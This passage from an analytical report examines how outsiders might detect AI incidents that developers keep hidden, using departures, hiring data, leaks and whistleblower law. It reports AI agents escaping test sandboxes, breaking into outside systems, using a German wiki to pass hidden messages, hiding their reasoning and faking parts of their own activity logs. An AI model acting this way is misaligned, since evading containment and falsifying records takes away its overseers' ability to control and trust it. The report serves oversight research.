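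Judged only by its circumstances, Coxon's resignation was a strong signal, because a technical employee had left abruptly, at a personal sacrifice, in the same summer that Anthropic disclosed three break-ins. But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to compete would lead it to cut corners in future. He also cited the recent cyber incidents across the industry as evidence of danger, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) names the attack on Hugging Face, a public incident at another company, as one reason he left.

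The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October predated Coxon's resignation, so a dataset that matched departures with later disclosures might list his departure as a successful prediction. No public evidence suggests that he knew about the applications.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at around the same time, but did not publicly explain why until late November. He had led an internal research infrastructure team, where he might well have seen a containment failure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He thought the company's belief in its own good intentions had made it too easy to justify compromises that kept it ahead. He also criticised its distrust of competitors, especially OpenAI, and urged Amodei and Altman to talk more, according to a Chinese news report,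 IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. He was objecting to a strategy that had developed over years, but anyone trying to interpret his departure in September could have relied only on his job title.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the company's internal records of the attack.

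OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that communicating with METR was his job. He believed he was fired for repeatedly warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denied having shared the company's intellectual property. The three also denied being the source for a press article about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

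Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the public statements. The dismissals are weak evidence of a further hidden incident, because neither OpenAI nor Korbak mentioned one when explaining them, and the attack that two of the three had investigated was already public. OpenAI disclosed more incidents in October, but no public evidence connects them with the dismissals.

The dismissals may matter more for their effect on later signals. In their open letter, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they are right, employees who learn of the next incident will be less likely to raise it inside the company or with outside researchers, and a lack of complaints from OpenAI staff will be less reassuring than before.

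### Reading a single departure

A departing employee's role matters because only some employees would know about a hidden incident. Security staff, incident responders and the engineers who run test environments are more likely to know than policy researchers or people who prepare training data. Seniority is a rougher guide, though executives usually hear about the worst cases. But someone in a relevant role may still not know about an incident. Zarkesh had a relevant job and gave reasons for leaving that had nothing to do with an incident.

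Giving up shares shows that a person is sincere, but not what they know. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth over a judgment about OpenAI's leaders, and his more specific allegation came later. Coxon's sacrifice was also harder to value than it first seemed, because he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He later promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

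The auditor research suggests paying attention to abrupt departures at unusual times. For an AI developer, these might include a security chief who leaves days before a launch, or an engineer who leaves without a new job shortly before a large block of shares vests. But several months can pass before an incident drives someone out, and Coxon's departure would have stood out on any test of timing. Unusual timing is therefore a reason to ask why someone left, but gives little basis for guessing the cause.

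What departing staff say can be more informative than any of these features if it is specific. Official reasons are often unreliable. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite research finding that directors generally do not give their true reasons for leaving. A public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade may be sincere, but it is a forecast about the technology, and the same person could have made it at a company with no incidents. Leike's complaint about priorities and Zarkesh's about strategy would also make sense at such a company. Aschenbrenner's reference to a major security incident would not, because it implied that a particular event had happened, which other people could confirm or deny.

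## Security hiring and reassigned engineers

A company that has lost control of a model or found an intruder on its network needs people to investigate and make repairs. If it recruits them, anyone can count its job advertisements. But companies also hire security staff when nothing has gone wrong, and they can get help faster without advertising.

### From an incident to a job advertisement

After an incident, a company often brings in outside specialists first. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025) list forensic analysis and legal advice among the costs a firm may face at the start of a data breach. Outside investigators can start within days under a confidential contract, so the public sees nothing. Managers usually need the results before they know which permanent staff they lack, and they then have to find the money and write an advertisement. The advertisement may therefore appear months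 after the incident. Interviews and notice periods may delay the new employee's start by several more months.

Revelio Labs, a firm that sells workforce data, looked at 48 of the largest breaches of the previous ten years in *How Do Data Breaches Impact Hiring?* and found that companies often hired security staff after a breach rather than before. Gandal, Moore and colleagues note in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that companies that spend more on security often appear to have more incidents, because much of the spending comes after an incident.

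### What job advertisements record

Researchers who study hiring often use data from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected American job advertisements from more than 40,000 websites. The company removed duplicates and labelled each advertisement with its date, employer, occupation and required skills. An outsider could build a similar dataset for a few AI developers by saving their careers pages every week.

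A job posting shows that a company wants to hire, but not whether it succeeds, and one posting may cover several positions. Job postings also miss contractors, outside security firms, training for existing staff and employees who move from other teams.

### Hiring after data breaches

The most detailed evidence on how breaches affect hiring comes from a study by Sarah Bana, Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin, Sebastian Steffen and Xiupeng Wang, published in MIS Quarterly in 2025 after drafts in 2021 and 2022. The 2022 draft, *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, used job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 to compare 1,435 organisations that had announced a breach with 87,628 that never had.

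For each breached organisation, the researchers compared the six months before its first breach became public with the six months after. They then subtracted the change at unbreached organisations over the same period to remove trends that affected both groups, a method called difference-in-differences. They also allowed for each organisation's usual habits and for seasonal patterns in its industry.

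| Type of job and breach | Change in the chance of advertising in a given month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Security jobs, all breaches | +2.1 |
| Security jobs, hacking and card fraud only | +3.6 |
| Security jobs, lost paper or devices only | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Security jobs, breaches with heavy media coverage | +6.6 |
| Legal and public relations jobs, all breaches | +2.1 |
| All other jobs, all breaches | +0.8 (not significant) |

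The lack of a clear change in other jobs suggests that the breaches, rather than general expansion, caused the extra security hiring. But the effect is small. Breached organisations advertised at least one security job in 25 per cent of months on average. If that is roughly the figure without a breach, the likelihood ratio for such an advertisement is 27.1 divided by 25, or about 1.08. That would raise an estimated 10 per cent chance of an incident to about 11 per cent.

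A frontier developer probably advertises security jobs every month, so only a change in the number could be informative. After a breach, organisations advertised about 0.4 more security jobs a month than they otherwise would have, a rise of about 11 per cent on the pre-breach average of 3.7. The final version of the study estimates that the average breached firm was willing to pay about $62,000 a year in extra wages for security, legal and public relations staff combined, which might not cover one engineer at a large AI company.

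The study's definition of security jobs is also broad. It includes database administrators and systems analysts, many of whom do ordinary computing work. The researchers repeated the test using the skills listed in each advertisement instead of its job title and found a slightly smaller rise, of 1.6 points.

The chance that a company advertised a security job rose by 1.3 percentage points in the first three months after the announcement and by 3.4 in the next three, with no clear rise in the monthly figures until the third month. These delays are measured from the public announcement rather than from the company's discovery of the breach. Some state laws give companies up to 60 days to report a breach, so a company that took all 60 and then followed the average pattern would start advertising about five months after the discovery.

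After a breach, firms may hire public relations staff sooner than security workers. The 2021 draft, *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches*, found that they did. The 2022 draft, which counted public relations staff together with lawyers, found no such gap, but the final version again reports that public relations staff are often hired first. This is unlikely to help anyone looking for an undisclosed incident, because a company has little need for more publicists while the incident is secret, unless it expects the news to get out.

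### Why a secret incident may produce less hiring

After breaches with heavy media coverage, a company's chance of advertising a security job rose by 6.6 percentage points, compared with a small rise after other breaches. Sorting breaches by Google searches instead of news articles gave a similar result. *Treating the Symptoms or the Cause*, a conference poster by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues from the same project, reports that the pattern held when the researchers changed the threshold for heavy coverage.

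Public pressure may explain why companies hired more after widely covered breaches, as the researchers suggest, or serious breaches may both attract more coverage and need more repairs. The number of stolen records does not explain the pattern well, since it had almost no correlation with media coverage outside the 21 largest breaches, but a breach can be serious in other ways. An undisclosed incident gets no coverage, so the closest comparison is the breaches that the press largely ignored, and the hiring response to those was small.

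The study also includes only breaches that became public. Bana and colleagues accept that most breaches go undetected or unreported, so some of the 87,628 organisations classed as unbreached must have had one. That probably makes the measured effect slightly too small. More importantly, the data cannot show how a company hires when it is trying to keep an incident secret. It might recruit normally or avoid job advertisements that would raise questions.

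### Security products after ransomware attacks

Companies can also respond to an attack by buying new software. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, a workshop paper by Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), studied 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers matched each organisation with one of similar size in the same industry that was not known to have been attacked, then used a commercial database to compare the security products both groups had in 2018 and 2022.

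Both groups started with products for an average of about 1.5 of the five security functions in a widely used American framework (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover). By 2022, the average was 2.4 for the attacked organisations and 1.9 for the others. Attacked organisations also added about 0.9 more of the twelve product categories, and turned more to the largest vendors and to vendors that sell several kinds of security product. The difference in the total number of products was not statistically significant. The attacks seem to have led organisations to fill gaps in their defences more than to buy extra products of the kinds they already had.

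This finding is hard to use as a signal. The 2022 data come two or three years after the attacks, so they do not show how soon anyone could have noticed the purchases. The sample also contains only disclosed attacks, and AI developers may not follow the same pattern. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing other companies' software with its own, partly written by Claude. A product database could therefore show Anthropic using fewer outside products while its security improved.

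### Why AI developers are always hiring

Growth alone can make an AI developer advertise more security jobs. Anthropic had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, more than double the number a few months earlier, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). The breached organisations in Bana's study were also growing. They advertised 31 per cent more security jobs in the six months after a breach than in the six months before, but they also advertised 26 per cent more jobs of all kinds. Security's share of the advertisements rose only from 2.26 to 2.35 per cent.

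Developers also hire to meet goals they have already published. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of the company's models among its priorities, and warns that many of its goals will need large company-wide efforts. In spring 2025 the company announced that it would build an in-house security team with expertise in incident response and in advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for long periods). NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reports that it also planned to start sweeping its offices for surveillance devices. The company presented the changes as a routine safety update, and no incident is known to have prompted them, though an outsider could easily have concluded that Anthropic had caught a spy.

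A hiring drive can also come just before a disclosure by chance. On 16 July 2026, OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reported that Anthropic was recruiting 32 safety and security specialists. Two weeks later the company disclosed three break-ins by its models. But Anthropic found the break-ins in a review it began only after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so they cannot have been the reason for the recruitment. The new staff were also meant to stop people from using Claude for things like weapons development and fraud, which is different work from containing a model during a test.

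### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The company moved about 150 product engineers, equal to more than 6 per cent of its staff at the end of 2025, to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

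Anthropic described the effort publicly on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), almost five months after it began. Job boards could not have revealed it sooner, because a company does not need to advertise when it moves its own staff. Customers might have noticed a shortage of new features that spring, but that could have had many causes.

Some people misunderstood the timing even after the announcement. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic "is seconding 150 product engineers", as though the move were a response to the break-ins disclosed in July. By then most of the teams had been back at their usual work for weeks or months.

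Anthropic says it moved the engineers because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff were using more AI agents than its existing methods could monitor, and its computing systems were growing quickly. It does not cite an incident as a reason, and it had not yet discovered any of the three break-ins when it moved them.

The August post also describes another problem from that spring. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained models on their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, in a fraction of its training runs. This can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Someone who heard about the reassigned engineers in April and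 guessed that something had gone wrong inside Anthropic would have been right in a sense. But Anthropic does not give the training faults as the reason for moving the engineers, and the faults did not involve a break-in.

Anthropic reassigned staff on a similar scale when it delayed pretraining. Mathur reports that the company was adding more than 100 people, including some senior technical leaders, to the dozens it had already moved. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing that many issues could occupy many engineers even if there had been no incident.

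A developer that wanted to keep an incident quiet would have good reason to move existing staff rather than hire, because moving staff is quicker and attracts less attention. The staff involved would still know about the move.

### Measuring a surge

An outsider who wants to know whether a developer's security hiring is unusual needs to allow for the company's growth and for changes across the industry. A simple estimate of the number of security advertisements to expect is

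expected number = all advertisements this quarter × security's usual share × change in that share at peer companies

In this invented example, a developer normally advertises 200 jobs a quarter, 20 of them in security. This quarter it advertises 300, including 42 in security. Security's usual share is 10 per cent, so overall growth alone would raise the expected number of security jobs from 20 to 30. At comparable companies, security's share has risen from 8 to 10 per cent, a factor of 1.25, which raises the expected number to 37.5. The table uses the Poisson distribution, as in the earlier example of staff departures.

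| Adjustment | Expected security advertisements | Chance of 42 or more in an ordinary quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Less than 0.01% |
| Company's growth | 30 | 2% |
| Growth and the peers' trend | 37.5 | 25% |

Security job advertisements have more than doubled, but the increase is unremarkable after both adjustments. Suppose an incident would raise the expected number by 11 per cent, the average rise in Bana's study. A count of 42 would then be about 1.3 times as probable with an incident as without one, so an estimated 10 per cent chance of an incident would rise to about 13 per cent. This may still be too high, because companies often publish advertisements in batches, which makes large counts more common than the Poisson distribution predicts.

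Adjusting for hiring at peer companies is difficult because there are few frontier developers, and at a company as large as Google it is hard to separate AI security jobs from the rest. If several developers were hiding incidents at the same time, their hiring would rise together and the adjustment would mask the increase. An outsider should therefore look at the figures with and without it.

The type of job advertised may be more useful than the number of vacancies. The rise in Bana's study came from roles such as information security analyst, not from network architects or network support staff. The researchers concluded that breached firms were mainly trying to detect and analyse threats. At an AI developer, several sudden vacancies for people to rebuild test sandboxes or monitor agents would fit a containment failure better than a general increase in security hiring would. They would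 also fit preparation for a more capable model, so an outsider would still need to find out what had changed before the advertisements appeared.

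## Accounts leaked by employees

A leaked account can specify the event, date and system involved, which a late release or a resignation cannot. If an employee tells a journalist that a particular model escaped its sandbox in a particular week, others can search for server logs from that week, ask the company about the claim, and compare its answer with later disclosures.

The drawback is that readers usually know very little about the source. "People familiar with the matter" could mean the engineer who ran the test, a lawyer who read a summary of it, or a friend of either. The journalist knows which, but has normally promised not to reveal it.

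### Grading a leak

The weight an outsider should give a leak as evidence of an incident depends on how the sources know what they claim, how many of them are independent, whether they have documents, how specific their claims are, and why they are talking.

First-hand knowledge probably matters most in judging a leaked account. An employee who read the logs may misjudge why a model did something but is unlikely to be wrong about whether it did it, while one who heard about it from a colleague could be wrong about both.

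Additional sources help only if they learned of the event separately, so a leak and its retelling in the press count as one signal. Readers can seldom tell whether a second source is repeating the first, or whether two newspapers spoke to the same people.

Leaked documents record exact wording and are hard for a company to deny. In March 2026, a data leak exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic called Claude Mythos its most powerful model. When Fortune (2026) asked about it, the company acknowledged that it was training and testing a new model. No employee leaked this draft, but documents leaked by an employee could prompt a similar acknowledgement.

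Specific claims are easier to check, so a source who makes a false one risks being caught. If the source has a motive, such as a grudge or a wish to slow AI development, that is a reason to check the claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

These grades apply to individual claims because a single article can contain a first-hand account of an event, a rumour about its cause and a prediction.

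### What Reuters' sources said about the German wiki

On 4 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. Outside researchers had found the agents' edits on the public site, so that part of the story did not depend on a leak. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* points out that the researchers worked only from what the agents had written there.

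Reuters needed inside sources for two other claims in its report, which NDTV syndicated as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted widening the inquiry.

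The claim that OpenAI knew has some support outside the company. The researchers saw OpenAI employees visit the wiki repeatedly after the episode. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew, but not that executives did or that anyone decided to conceal it.

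On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before Reuters published, OpenAI had told an authority but not the public, so the incident was not strictly undisclosed by then.

The claim about resistance has more sources but is harder to check, because it concerns conversations inside the company. OpenAI replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". This denial covers only the legal team and one incident, whereas Reuters' sources had described resistance from several people to a wider inquiry. Lawyers might also have advised a narrow scope without regarding that as discouragement. OpenAI added that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

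In a later statement, OpenAI did not say what it had known or when. If it had first heard of the incident from Reuters, it would have had strong reason to say so. The omission is therefore modest evidence for the sources' account.

The claims also became stronger as others retold them. Nolan wrote that Reuters had quoted unnamed OpenAI employees who said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. The syndicated text calls its sources "people familiar with the matter" and doesn't mention such pressure, though Reuters may have added it in a later version. Engadget wrote that staff had met resistance when they wanted to investigate the wiki incident itself. Anyone grading a leak should find the earliest wording available.

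Later that month, the New York Times reported a similar conflict, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Staff had reportedly warned that OpenAI was supervising its model tests too loosely, and executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. This makes the Reuters account more plausible, especially if the two outlets had different sources.

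### Axios on unreleased models

The Axios report of 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), had far more sources but much less that could be checked. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Their accounts ranged from claims about how models behaved to fears about what executives might do.

| Claim | Can outsiders check it? | Other evidence |
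|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones | Partly | Both have published mathematics produced with unreleased models |
| Advanced internal models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story | Not without a model, test or date | OpenAI found that the reasoning of its public model Astra revealed less about misbehaviour |
| Models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests | Not without a model, test or date | Both companies have disclosed earlier escapes |
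| Staff are debating whether to stop releasing or training frontier models | Partly | OpenAI's chief scientist publicly proposed limits on development |
| Executives will choose profits over safety | No, because it is a fear about the future | – |

Anthropic had already confirmed part of the first claim. In August it described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release. So an unreleased model is not a sign that the company found it too dangerous.

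The claims about hidden reasoning and containment are the most relevant to an undisclosed incident. They are plausible given what OpenAI has published about Astra. But Mills's sources did not name a specific event, and a model can be hard to contain in a test that staff designed to provoke escapes.

Two dozen sources are good evidence that some people at these companies are worried, but not that most are. Anthropic alone had about 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, so two dozen people would be about 1 per cent of its staff, and not all of the sources worked there, since the article covers two companies and also draws on people outside both. But many employees who share a worry will never tell a journalist.

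An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost, citing its delayed pretraining. Neither reply addresses the claims about hidden reasoning. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article also includes no response from an executive to the charge about profits. Companies often decline to discuss internal tests, so these gaps are weak evidence that the claims are true.

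The debates had not led to a general halt. Exame reports that neither company had announced one, and that OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation the day before the article appeared.

The article is much weaker evidence of a hidden incident than a credible leak, for which the earlier example used a likelihood ratio of 20. The figures here are also invented, but if staff would voice such worries in 60 per cent of quarters with a serious undisclosed incident and 40 per cent of quarters without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. That would raise an estimated 10 per cent probability of an incident to about 14 per cent.

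### The Q* reports of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. On 22 November Reuters reported, citing two people, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which had solved mathematical problems at the level of schoolchildren. The sources described the letter as one of several factors in the dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to questions.

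Reuters also reported that OpenAI had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said the message had only alerted employees to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

Later evidence supported parts of the leak. Altman soon called it an "unfortunate leak", which implied that real information had got out. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry. In September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, and press reports said that o1 was Strawberry. If they were right, the sources had pointed to an important line of research almost a year before the public saw it.

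The supposed danger and the letter's role remain disputed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said they did so because he had withheld information from the board and misled it. Nobody has shown that Q* caused a safety failure. An outsider who took the story as evidence of an internal incident would probably have been wrong, even though the sources were right about the project.

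### What studies of corporate misconduct found

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. They credited employees with about 17 per cent of detections, the media and industry regulators with 13 per cent each, auditors with 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 7 per cent.

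Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. In health care, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, they exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. In 82 per cent of cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties as a result of speaking up.

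The 17 per cent figure is a share of frauds that came to light, so it overstates the chance that an employee will expose any given fraud. The same economists later estimated that about a third of frauds are detected. Multiplying the two figures gives about 6 per cent. This is rough, because the studies used different samples and definitions, but it is well below the 20 per cent leak rate in the earlier invented example. If only 6 per cent of incidents leaked and false leaks still appeared in 1 per cent of quarters without an incident, a leak would have a likelihood ratio of 6 instead of 20. It would raise a 10 per cent estimate to 40 per cent instead of 69, and the absence of a leak would barely lower the estimate.

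AI incidents may leak more often than frauds do, since reporters follow AI developers closely and many engineers can see the same research systems. The study cannot show how often leaks are false, because it excluded lawsuits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for small sums, to filter out frivolous accusations.

Employees also reveal information without meaning to expose anyone. In *Tone at the Bottom* (2022), Dennis Campbell and Ruidi Shang used statistical analysis of employees' anonymous Glassdoor reviews to estimate each company's risk of misconduct, then compared the estimates with records of official penalties. The text of the reviews helped to predict violations even after they accounted for factors such as company size, performance and past violations. It also helped to predict later whistleblower complaints.

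A measure like this can rank companies usefully and still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, it flags 70 per cent of companies with a serious violation and 20 per cent of the rest. If 100 of 1,000 companies have a serious violation, it flags 70 of them and 180 others, so 72 per cent of its flags are false alarms.

Predicting incidents from employee reviews would probably work less well for frontier developers. There are too few of them to train a statistical model on, and penalty records often concern pay, pollution or workplace safety. Hundreds of employees may notice those problems, but only one team may know about an escaped model. Reviews might still reveal that employees are afraid to report problems, which would be a reason to assume a higher base rate of undisclosed incidents.

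### Who can speak, and about what

Most AI employees who talk to journalists have little legal protection. Their contracts usually forbid them to share confidential information, and they may have valuable shares at stake, as the earlier dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement terms showed. *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) reports that several current OpenAI employees endorsed an open letter about AI risks in June 2024 but withheld their names because they feared retaliation. Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who was dismissed within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination, which she denies.

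The main laws and proposals protect reports to officials or within the company.

| Law or proposal | Who is protected | Subject of the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law | In force since January 2026 |
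| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Applied to the AI Act from August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Not passed |

SB 53 protects employees responsible for incident risk when they report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an infrastructure engineer who discovers an escaped agent may not count as responsible for incident risk, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

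SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if it could reach the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the law for limiting safety disclosures in this way, but it separately protects reports that a developer has broken its provisions. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, an employee could report a broken containment rule without predicting a catastrophe. If the company had broken no rule and the danger was below the threshold, as was arguably the case with the Hugging Face attack, the employee might have no protection under this law.

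In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a channel where people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects people who go to the public in limited circumstances, such as when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. An employee in San Francisco can use the channel, but European law probably could not stop an American employer from dismissing them.

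Since Anthropic's stock-market listing, federal securities law has also protected employees who report fraud against its shareholders. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. These provisions could cover a report that Anthropic had misled investors about a serious incident, but not a report of an incident that the company had made no misleading statement about and had no duty to disclose.

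Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, it would let employees take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and would entitle those who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. It offers whistleblowers no reward. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

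*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a separate House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. What happens to SB 53's whistleblower rules would then depend on the act's final text.

Congress can also obtain employees' accounts without a new law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate AI companies. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm. A subpoena would give an employee a legal reason to speak, but public testimony would identify them.

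### Fabricated and self-serving leaks

A false leak can be as detailed as a true one, so the details are useful only once someone has checked them. Soon after the Q* story, somebody posted what looked like an internal OpenAI letter on 4chan, an anonymous online forum. It gave technical details of a system called QUALIA that had supposedly broken a widely used form of encryption. Nobody has authenticated the letter, and no later event has supported it. Language models have since made it much easier to forge a document like this.

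Accurate leaks can also serve a company's interests. After the Mythos draft was exposed, Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* questioned whether the episode was advertising, since talk of a model's dangers also makes it sound impressive. There is no evidence that Anthropic leaked the draft deliberately. But a company might welcome a vague story about a frighteningly capable model, and would not welcome one about a particular break-in that it failed to report. The second kind of story is therefore less likely to be promotion, though a competitor or an investor betting against the company's shares might invent it.

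Employees have motives too. Some of the people who spoke to Axios thought companies should stop training new models, and they may have chosen their examples with that in mind. Others may hope to win a dispute with a manager. The health-care figures are a reason not to dismiss such people, because the prospect of a large payment seems to have led people to expose more real frauds.

### Checking a claim without exposing its source

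Companies sometimes try to identify anonymous sources. In 2016 Barclays chief executive Jes Staley tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a senior recruit, and British regulators later fined him about £642,000. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending employees copies of an email that differed only in the number of spaces between sentences. With one or two spaces in each gap, twelve gaps allow 4,096 different copies. A regulator who receives a document should therefore avoid quoting it or showing the company a copy.

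Questions to the company can also identify a source. Suppose 200 employees know an agent escaped, 30 know which test it was running, and four know that a manager decided not to report the escape. If a regulator asks about the escape, any of the 200 could be the source, but if it asks about the manager's decision, the company can narrow the source to those four.

A safer method is to request records the company would hold even if no one had leaked. The regulator could ask for every alert about unexpected internet access over three months, instead of the alert on the day the source named. It could also send the same request to several developers, and ask everyone on a team the same interview questions so that the source does not stand out. Before doing any of this, it should issue an equally broad order to preserve records, because even a vague question may prompt someone at the company to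 delete them.

The regulator also needs records that could prove the source wrong. If an agent reached an outside website, that day's network logs should show the connection. Since METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, it would be better to compare the developer's records with those of the cloud provider or the website. In the wiki case, investigators could have started from the site's public edits and server logs without mentioning an employee.

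However, broad questions are easier to evade. After the Hugging Face attack, Casar and Representative Pat Ryan wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The letter exposed no source, but OpenAI did not have to reply. If only two or three people know about an incident, even a regulator that can require an answer cannot ask about it without risking exposing the source. The regulator may then have to let the source decide whether to accept that risk, or wait until more people know.

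## How the hidden incidents of 2026 came to light

By late 2026 the public had learned of several incidents that AI developers had known about for weeks or months. We can now check whether a delay, a framework change, a departure, a hiring surge or a leak gave any warning of them. The table lists the main cases, with the Hugging Face attack for comparison.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Disclosure lag | Who revealed it |
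|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub post by OpenAI's restricted long-horizon model | Before mid-May 2026 | Not stated | 20 July | About ten weeks, if staff noticed at once | OpenAI |
| Messages on a German wiki | 11 May to 22 June, with more edits on 1 and 2 July | Probably 21 June | 4 September | About 75 days | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| Break-in at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | About 43 days | Australia's prime minister |
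| Irregular's tests: Anthropic's models | April and May | Late July | 30 July | At most nine days | Anthropic |
| Irregular's tests: OpenAI's and Meta's models | May | Late July | By August | Days or weeks | The two companies |
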